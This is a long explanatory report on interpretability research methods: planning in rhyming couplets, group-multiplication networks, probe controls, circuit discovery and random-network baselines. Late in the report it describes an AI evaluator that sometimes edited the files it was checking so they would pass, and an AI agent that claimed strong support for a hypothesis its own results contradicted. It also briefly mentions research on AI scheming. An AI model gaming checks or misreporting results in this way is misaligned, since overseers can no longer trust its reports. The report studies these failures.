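Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a rough copy of the model. On a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones, the best copy of a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention weights at their original values. The copy then produces exactly the original output, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.

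An attribution graph is a map of these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a feature for a rhyming sound has an activation of 2, and its connection to a "rabbit" feature has a strength of 0.6, it adds 1.2 to that feature's input. A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. Researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups.

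The method can't explain why an attention head attended where it did, because it fixes the attention weights. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The copy can also compute the right output in a different way from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a transcoder that perfectly reproduces the output of a two-step toy network in one step. This kind of error would hide an intermediate plan more easily than it would invent one. Still, a graph is only a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening on the real model.

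### The carrot and the rabbit

The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the graph back from "rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. These fed features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

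Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude more likely to end the line with "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line-break token.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude changed the wording to suit "habit", producing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

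Lindsey and colleagues tested this more widely by injecting "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is good evidence that Claude can write towards a word researchers supply, but it doesn't show how often Claude chooses one in advance by itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

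Researchers outside Anthropic don't have access to Haiku's weights or transcoder, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that open versions of the method have reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, but that features for rhymes often look imprecise. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with a more exact rhyme feature.

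### Choosing a rhyme and leading up to it

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the future word. Ameisen also worked on the original study, so this follow-up is not fully independent.

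They studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task required planning only a word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and ablating them made "an" less likely.

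The results for couplets were weaker, so the paper's title fits them less well than it fits the choice between "a" and "an". At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen steered the features for rhyming sounds towards a new rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their normal rhymes. But the new second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme. With the steering still on, the new rhyme was as likely to end the original second line as the one written under steering. The larger models usually retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line when they were near the end of the second.

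In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model.

Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by removing the last word of the second line and giving the model the rest of that line without the first. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance, the earlier words were already leading to the rhyme. All the models scored above chance, and lines written under steering generally scored about as well as ordinary ones. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested.

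The steering result by itself doesn't establish this. Changing what a model stores about the last word of the first line is much like changing the word itself, so a model that looked back at that word only when it needed a rhyme would switch rhymes too. The test with the first line removed is better evidence. It may have given a more positive result than Hanna and Ameisen's test because the models in their test could still get the rhyme from the first line, however the second line was worded. The preparation may also be brief. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in four examples, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

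### Which models use the line break

An effect at the line break is more informative, because the line break is a separate token from the word that sets the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui then used activation patching on 14 open models in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They replaced the activations at one token with those from a poem that had a different rhyme, and measured how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme.

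| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The line break had little or no effect in the other ten models either (0–7%). In the largest model of each family, though, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break. The largest Qwen and Llama models therefore store information about the rhyme at the line break without relying on it. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that bring the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of poems, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large for the small sample to explain.

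Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break and a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't. Nobody yet knows why the models differ. The difference between model families might explain why the Jacobian-lens experiment on poetry failed to replicate in a Qwen model.

These replications are only partial, because they mainly measured changes in the rhyming sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words. A model that stores "rhymes with -ight" at the line break has a less specific plan than one that stores "night".

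### Three claims tested on small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) separately tested three parts of Anthropic's claim on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. It used seven set-ups that combined the models with public cross-layer transcoders and different rhymes.

| Claim | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Held in all seven set-ups |
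| That position is the line break | Not found |
| Features for the planned word are active there before the line begins | Not found |

The only position where the intervention worked was almost always the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. In a wider analysis of 444 pairings of a poem with an alternative rhyme, the intervention had a detectable effect in 247, always at that token. Random features also tended to have their largest effect there, though a much smaller one, so this is probably just where any added vector most directly influences the next word. Only two set-ups made the injected word likely enough to change the text, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

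Because these prompts stopped just before the rhyme, the models had little left to plan. Jacopin therefore also let them write the whole last line and intervened at the line break before it. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word "around", but the injection didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still fits the poem's rhyme.

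Jacopin patched the line break in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that differed before that point only in the word that set the rhyme. Replacing the whole residual stream there with the other poem's, at every layer, produced that poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The vectors at the line break differed between the paired poems, so the model had stored something about the rhyming word but did not use it for the rhyme.

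Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence about this model in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Given the carrot prompt, an instruction-tuned version answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found that features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. But the same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, a feature for the "1" that specifies this item was active several tokens early. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket before writing the sorting instruction.

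### Features that write a word and features that plan it

Anthropic found its features by tracing back from the word "rabbit". This method can find a feature that was active long before the word and affected it only through other features. Jacopin had no tool for making attribution graphs with the public transcoders, so scanned their decoder vectors instead. A decoder vector is what a feature adds to the model's activations. Jacopin kept the features whose vectors pointed most clearly towards rhyming words.

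Adding a feature found this way makes the model likely to produce that feature's word next, which explains why "around" appeared at the start of the line. A planning feature has to work differently, because Claude wrote six other words before "rabbit". The planning feature's decoder vector may mainly influence later features and not point clearly towards the word, in which case a scan would miss it. Two teams could therefore run the same intervention on one model and disagree about whether the model plans, only because they chose their features differently.

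Jacopin also checked every feature active at the line break, but still used decoder vectors to decide which ones looked like plans. Nainani and colleagues' criteria have the same weakness. Patching avoids it by replacing everything at the line break, so no one has to choose features. Patching found no plan in Gemma 2 2B either, so the choice of features is probably not the main reason for the negative result in that model. The other small models in Jacopin's study were not tested this way, but Ma and Rui's patching of similarly small models also found almost no effect.

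Jacopin thinks the result limits where Anthropic's finding applies but doesn't refute it. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and it may have a mechanism they lack. Gemma 2 2B also rhymed only 20–42% of the time on the kind of poem used for patching, so it may be too weak at the task to need a plan. Results from Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B show that some larger open models do use the line break.

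Jacopin suggests looking for the smallest model that reproduces the whole finding, including features for the planned word at the line break. Gemma 2 9B would be a good model to start with, since steering it at the line break changes the rhyme. Tracing back from its rhyming words could show whether the model represents a particular word at the line break or only a sound.

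## How a study can confirm its own starting assumption

Jacopin looked for planning features among those that point towards a rhyming word, so the search could only find plans of that form. Many studies contain an assumption like this, which researchers can later mistake for a result. This happened with the surround that researchers added to the place-cell training targets for navigation networks, and Hoel accuses the global workspace study of the same circularity. The problem is easier to detect in a network small enough for researchers to test every possible input than in a large model, where nobody knows the right answer.

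### Three explanations of one small network

The network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles a group and the combining operation group multiplication. The network has one hidden layer.

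Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, began with the earlier finding that a network can do clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms. They realised that this method is a special case of something more general. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, replaces each member of a group with a matrix $\rho$, so that combining two members becomes matrix multiplication. They proposed that the network turns the shuffles $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

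$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is correct, undoing it puts every card back in place, and the trace is as large as it can be. On a clock face, the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by $\theta$ has a trace of $2\cos\theta$. For 3 + 4, the answer 7 leaves no rotation and scores 2. The answer 8 leaves a rotation of 30 degrees and scores 1.73, and the answer 1 leaves a rotation of 180 degrees and scores −2.

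The evidence for the theory looked strong. Scores from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and discarding the rest of the output lowered the loss by 70%. The weights at both ends of the network used almost only these two representations, and the hidden layer seemed to contain the product matrices. Ablating the parts specified by the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

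Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but concluded instead that it sorts shuffles into cosets. Among the whole numbers, for example, the even numbers form a subgroup because adding two of them gives another even number. The cosets of this subgroup are the even numbers and the odd numbers. With cards, one coset might contain every shuffle that moves the card in place 5 to place 2.

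Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place $k$, and the second moves the card in place $m$ to place 1. The card from place 5 then ends up in place 1 only if $k$ and $m$ are the same. A neuron can test this by addition. It receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when $k$ is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the same numbers with opposite signs for $m$, so the sum is zero only when $k$ and $m$ match. For example, if both are 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0, but if $k$ is 2 and $m$ is 4, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed, which gives a positive output for those mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

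Most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. For a possible answer $c$, the number of cards it puts in the same places as the correct shuffle, minus 1, is exactly the trace for one of the two representations. The correct answer matches on all five cards and scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped matches on three and scores 2. A network that counts matching cards can therefore produce the outputs expected of one that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind and show that weights based on these cosets also concentrate on the same representations. The ablations don't distinguish the two accounts either, because these weights matter under both.

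In one experiment that did separate the two accounts, Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4. If the neurons check for zero, this should help, because every mismatch now gives a positive number. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They also found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1.

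But the coset account was incomplete too. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of representation theory do describe the weights, but they act on a small set of vectors, five in this case, and only rearrange them. A neuron's input from each shuffle depends on which vector ends up where, so it takes only a few values, as the coset account requires.

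Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. A bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. With the new one, the program ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, either the explanation is still incomplete or the proof is too loose. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) applies the coset idea to clock arithmetic, where the matrix account began, by describing the networks that perform it in terms of approximate cosets.

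Chughtai and colleagues' mathematics was correct, but they took most of their tests from the study of clock arithmetic, and those tests checked whether the network was consistent with matrix multiplication. A theory-first study can guard against confirming its own starting assumption by stating a rival explanation in advance and looking for an experiment where the two predict different results, such as the absolute-value test.

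### Probes and the labels they learn

Theory-first studies that use probes also risk confirming their own assumptions, because researchers choose the labels. A probe may predict those labels accurately because the network's activations encode them, or because the probe learned the task from its training data.

To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired each real task with a meaningless one. In the real task, a probe had to name each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in all sentences. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. The researchers tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

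| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task, but the large MLP could learn almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

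Control tasks, which give words random tags, have their own assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, but other tests suggested it was the most selective probe. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe, not the representation.

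Researchers still use the idea, with controls that fit the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching in activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

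A control task can't test whether the labels were the right ones to look for. In a well-known early example, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) studied BERT using tasks from older language software, which worked in stages, starting with parts of speech and sentence structure and ending with which words refer to the same person or thing. The study found information for these stages in BERT's layers in the expected order.

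The order of the stages was a real finding, since it could have come out differently, but the stages were assumed, because every probe looked for one of them. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, later examined a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one. They found that even the information for a single stage, parts of speech, was spread across layers with different specialisations, and concluded that the pipeline might be less neat than it seemed. Neither study tested whether BERT divides the work into stages that no linguist has named. These models are now old, but the same question applies to any study that takes its list of categories from a theory.

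### Names and examples chosen afterwards

Data-first studies don't need labels at the start, but researchers have to name what they find. If they choose a name to fit certain examples, they can't use those same examples to test it. Readers also tend to see the most striking examples, which may be unusual.

The coset study began when Stander and colleagues noticed a neuron whose inputs fell into a few separate clusters, which matched the cosets of a subgroup. To find out whether this was an isolated case, they measured the hidden neurons of 228 networks, including some trained on shuffles of six cards. For each neuron and subgroup, they added up the variance within each coset and divided the sum by the neuron's total variance. A neuron that takes exactly one value per coset scores 0. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for their best-fitting subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored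 below one in a million.

The group of permutations of five cards has 156 subgroups, and the group for six cards has 1,455, so each neuron had many chances to match one. Scores this low are probably not due to luck, but running the same search on networks with random weights would show how low scores can get by chance.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a tetrahedron and an icosahedron, whose corners they extracted directly from the weights of two networks. These pictures are memorable, but they don't show how often the structure occurs or how much of the network's behaviour it explains. The share of five-card networks for which the guarantee held, 45%, is more informative. Other data-first studies can report this kind of rate, as Lindsey and colleagues did for their attribution graphs. To test a name, researchers can write it down and have someone who hasn't seen the original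 examples use it to predict new examples, including weak and randomly chosen ones.

### One dataset, one circuit

Both kinds of study usually assume that a task has one mechanism. To find a circuit, researchers typically score every connection on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This always produces a single circuit, even if the model handles different examples in different ways.

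In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the assumption is false. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding problems, such as finding which box contains the key, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. On their scale, a faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one.

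| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. But the first two rows show that neither task's circuit can perform the other task, and 70% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in only one of the two tasks' circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, though a researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that addition and binding share one.

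The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or with passive sentences, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. A one-way result could mean that one mechanism contains the other. In one Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' earlier finding that models look up items differently depending on their place in the list.

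Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which clusters examples that depend on similar connections and then finds a circuit for each cluster. The method separated different tasks perfectly and also put the variants in the seven hardest pairs into different clusters. In four of these seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two when the examples were split at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

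The method replaces one assumption with weaker ones. It relies on the connection scores being accurate, and someone has to choose the number of clusters. In the within-task tests, the researchers set it to match the number of variants they had written, so these tests can't show how many mechanisms the model has. The random split is still a useful control that any circuit study could add.

### How much depends on the settings

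Circuit discovery also requires many technical choices, such as how to ablate components and how to score the output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how much these choices matter, using GPT-2 small and sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. The study combined seven kinds of choice, with every option taken from published software. Mahale fixed the plan and the success criteria before the main run. After one discovery method crashed, 15,840 combinations remained, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

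A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the computation happens and how many components it involves. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements. If three of four analyses place the computation in early layers and one places it in late layers, three of the six possible pairs disagree, and the flip rate is 50%. The measured rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of analyses) placed the computation in early layers with many components, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers with few.

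Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is a fairer measure of disagreement about location, but still high for two competent analysts studying the same model. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often (38.2%), so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. Fixing the output score, the most influential of the seven choices, still left a flip rate of 59.4% without the size correction. These results come from one small model and one task, and just over half of the surviving circuits used the same output score.

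Choosing the more faithful of two circuits can mean choosing the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic methods on four language-model tasks. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, in most tasks by how often it gave the same answer as the model. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the more faithful circuit reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

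These reversals were mostly small. The favoured circuit was worse by an average of one or two percentage points, and some disagreement is inevitable between two scores on two samples of prompts. The effect of the ablation method is more worrying. A separate test used hand-edited circuits on a task about comparing years. When the researchers replaced missing signals with ones from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 4.4% of pairs. When they used zeros instead, this rose to 53.4%, and the favoured circuit was worse by an average of about 26 points.

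Geng and colleagues think that ablation puts a circuit in an unnatural environment, and that faithfulness scores partly reflect how well the circuit happens to work there. They selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, including on new prompts. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair, so the 96 corrections need to be compared with how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking. For now, the practical test is to repeat an analysis with several reasonable settings and report how often the conclusion changes.

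### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and needs a similar check. Researchers should run their whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights, which can't have learned anything. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $n$ of them do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

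$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which match the trained one, this is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Probes on random networks do so well because the words carry much of the information, and a random network passes much of it on. BERT may still represent sentiment, but doing better than guessing doesn't show that it does, because a probe can use information that was already in the text.

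A test on place names had a more positive result. A probe on the word vectors that enter Pythia-160m explained about 45% of the variance in places' latitude and longitude. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the probe did far better on the trained network than on the random ones, so the trained network had learned something about geography beyond what was in its word vectors.

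This control suits both approaches, and researchers have already used it on sparse autoencoders. But it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. The paper gives an example in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one with only B. Researchers can tell them apart by forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network's output in every such test.

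The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This is reasonable for a data-first study that presents its result as a suggestion, but researchers who claim that a network works in a certain way need the same controls as anyone else.

### From results to conclusions

Researchers can also reintroduce an assumption when they write up their results. *The Story is Not the Science* ran its automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on 30 interpretability projects. AI research agents produced 20 of them, half to replicate known findings and half to answer open questions, and people wrote the other ten. The evaluator read each project's claims, reran its code and filled in a checklist. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check on whether the claims matched the evidence.

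In one replication, an AI agent was supposed to confirm a published circuit. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than having no circuit at all, but the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The researchers suspect that the agent remembered the published result. Another project reported that a circuit was important, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation.

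The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, plus 51 that they had missed. Some problems in the human projects were mundane but still prevented checking. For example, the published code for Prakash and colleagues' lookback study of beliefs included an invalid notebook file for the experiments on the BigToM dataset, which were meant to show that the mechanism extends beyond the researchers' own stories.

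These failure rates don't apply to published research in general. Most of the projects came from AI agents, a single failed item counted against a project, and an item failed if any of the evaluator's three runs failed it. The human experts were three of the paper's authors. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

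## What researchers advise about choosing and testing hypotheses

Good controls can show that an explanation is wrong, but by then researchers may have spent months on the wrong question. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the judgement needed to avoid this. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) describes it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda uses the term more broadly, for judgement in any research decision without an obvious right answer, such as which anomaly to pursue or which experiment will give a clear result.

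Olah and Nanda both think researchers have to learn research taste, and that they learn it slowly because testing an idea often takes months. Olah therefore recommends faster but less reliable feedback, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. Researchers can also compare their expectations with the results when someone else publishes an idea they once had. Nanda suggests guessing a mentor's answer before asking for it, and writing down predictions before running experiments.

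These habits also protect against overconfidence. In Nanda's experience, researchers usually start to trust their intuitions before those intuitions are any good. Nanda also warns in *My Research Process* that people who aren't sceptical enough don't notice their lack of scepticism while they work.

But mentors can pass on their own mistakes. In a reply to Olah's exercises, Christian Szegedy traced most past errors to following the criticism of respected mentors. Olah partly agrees but warns of survivorship bias, and suggests working out the best case for the taste of a rival school, of which interpretability has several.

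### Borrowing from the study of minds

Davies and Khakzar compare research on neural networks with psychology in the 1950s. Behaviourists tried to explain human behaviour through stimuli and responses alone, and couldn't account for language learning or working memory. Psychologists made progress on these once they began to study internal representations. Davies and Khakzar want a similar change in AI research, with the work divided clearly into "semantic interpretation", the study of what a network represents, and "algorithmic interpretation", the study of what operations it performs on those representations.

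Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophy can help clarify the field's concepts. Some researchers use "feature" for a direction in activation space, and others use it for a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the thing it stands for the content. This distinction lets researchers ask whether a model represents its user's mood, and separately whether it does so with one neuron or many. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. For comparison, biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating any one level as the real one.

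Another argument for starting with a theory is practical. The Transmitter's *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists* argues that neuroscientists without hypotheses do "random walk science". With so many possible experiments, each laboratory moves a short distance in whatever direction its last result suggested, and the field as a whole makes little progress. The article's counterexample is a study in which HyungGoo Kim and colleagues designed paths through a virtual-reality track on which two theories of dopamine made different predictions. The absolute-value test on the card-shuffling networks had the same purpose.

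*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a "learning mechanics", a theory modelled on physics rather than one about minds. It would provide quantitative predictions based on a network's architecture, data and training rule. The theory would mostly describe averages, while interpretability research would study the mechanisms of particular networks.

Borrowed concepts would not be worth using if experiments designed without them regularly let researchers predict more. The evidence so far is mixed. The theory-of-mind localizer did badly, and Han and colleagues got better results by selecting neurons for their effect on answers, but they still took their four domains from neuroscience. The philosophers' pluralism would be harder to defend if one way of dividing networks were best for all three of prediction, control and transfer to new models.

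### The warning from ape-language research

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. Admirers took this for a new compound word, but Washoe may just have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace's team later studied videos of its own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim often imitated signs the teachers had just made.

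In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI models scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. They criticise researchers for attributing human traits to models too readily and relying on anecdotes. They also object that the research lacks a strong theoretical framework, so they aren't advising researchers to give up theory.

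The warning applies to several of the cases in this report. A model that answers questions about Bob's and Carla's beliefs may only be tracking who has access to which information, and a striking transcript can't settle this, just as the swan example couldn't. Unlike Terrace, though, interpretability researchers can rerun the same trial thousands of times, replace the people with computers, and ablate whatever they think is responsible. If mentalistic labels usually passed such tests, the comparison with apes would be much weaker.

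### Starting from high-level representations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should start with patterns of activity across many neurons. They note that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and that few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

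Their main argument is that an explanation short enough to keep in mind has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. If it captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same.

They also point to a poor track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the components they had found did worse.

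The compression argument is an objection to short explanations of a whole model, not of single behaviours. It also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for "honesty" is an even shorter summary than a circuit and can miss unusual cases for the same reason. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms exist at many levels, so a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to start from the smallest parts.

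The track record is the better argument, although it covers only methods up to early 2025. The best rebuttal would be a case where researchers used a component-level explanation of a large model to predict a rare failure that representation-level methods had missed.

### Searching the network without a list of behaviours

In an essay on clean neurons, Cammarata favours nearly the opposite approach, studying neurons and their connections directly through many small experiments. Colleagues at Goodfire have since automated part of this. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, without deciding in advance what the groups might do.

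They ran ten million prompts through the model and estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the prediction at the last token. Their score resembles the one Han and colleagues used, but it multiplies the gradient by the neuron's whole activation instead of the difference in activation between two prompts. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then found closely linked groups.

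They tested each group on new prompts by removing it, which should change the prediction a lot, and by keeping it while removing nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers, which should change the prediction very little.

The search produced thousands of groups. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A language model sorted some of the groups by function, assigning 42.3% of them to common phrases such as "made up", 19.5% to suppressing particular words such as "fraction", and 3.7% to retrieval and computation.

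A broad search can find things that theory-first work misses, such as neurons that suppress "fraction", which no theory of cognition would have led anyone to look for. But it has found little so far about belief, planning or introspection, perhaps partly because the method finds frequent behaviours more easily and ignores everything before the last token. If better methods and more data didn't raise the 10.3% much, or if the groups' labels failed to predict their effects on new prompts, the search would have catalogued a lot but explained little.

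### Choosing problems by their use

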